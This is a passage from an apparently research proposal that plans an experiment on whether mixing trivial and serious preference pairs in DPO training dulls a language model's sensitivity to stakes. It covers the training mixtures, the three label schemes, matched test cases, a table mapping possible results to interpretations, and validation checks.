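The first five mixtures have the same number of pairs, so each model gets the same amount of training. But comparing them can't separate the harm of adding trivial pairs from the harm of having fewer serious ones. The last mixture makes this possible because it contains only the 2,000 serious pairs from the 10% mixture.

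The researchers would train on each mixture with three kinds of label. The first records only which answer won. The second adds a weight for how much harm the worse answer would do, based on annotators' comparisons between prompts. The third shuffles those weights at random among the pairs, because uneven weights may change training even when they are unrelated to harm. Five random seeds for each combination of mixture and label would make 90 runs, which is practical for a model with about 8 billion parameters.

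The trivial and serious pairs have to match in other respects, or the experiment will measure more than the effect of stakes. They should be similar in length, in annotator agreement and in how much the two answers differ, since all of these affect how strongly a pair influences the model. Both groups should include medical and household questions, so that the model can't infer the stakes from the subject. Some prompts should look alike but differ in stakes, like the earlier pair about vinegar, because equal weighting is most likely to do damage in those cases.

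Matched cases are the best measure for the test itself. The researchers would write 1,000 new cases, each with a high-stakes and a low-stakes version, and report how often the model takes a suitable precaution in each version, along with the gap between the two rates. Some cases should again call for the same action at both levels of stakes. With that many cases, the gap has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points in a single run, so the researchers could reasonably decide in advance that the smallest narrowing of the gap that matters is 5 points.

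| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The 10% mixture has a gap at least 5 points smaller than the same 2,000 serious pairs alone, and true harm weights restore most of it while shuffled weights don't | Mixing distorts the model's sense of stakes, and the missing sizes are the reason |
| With winner-only labels, every mixture keeps the gap clearly within 5 points of the value before preference training, and harm weights add nothing | Mixing does no meaningful damage in this model |
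| The gap shrinks just as much with serious pairs only | Preference training does damage, but mixing isn't the cause |
| The gap stays the same with winner-only labels and grows with harm weights | The labels leave out useful information, but leaving it out doesn't distort what the model already knows |
| Only the 1% mixture loses the gap, and longer training restores it | The model had too little practice on serious cases |

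If the pattern holds across seeds, the first result would confirm the worry and the second would refute it. Before accepting a refutation, the researchers should deliberately train one model to lose its sensitivity to stakes, for example on pairs in which the careless answer is always preferred, and confirm that the test detects the loss. They should also repeat the experiment on a second model family, since the same DPO recipe had almost no effect on three of the four newer models that Dhoot and colleagues tried.
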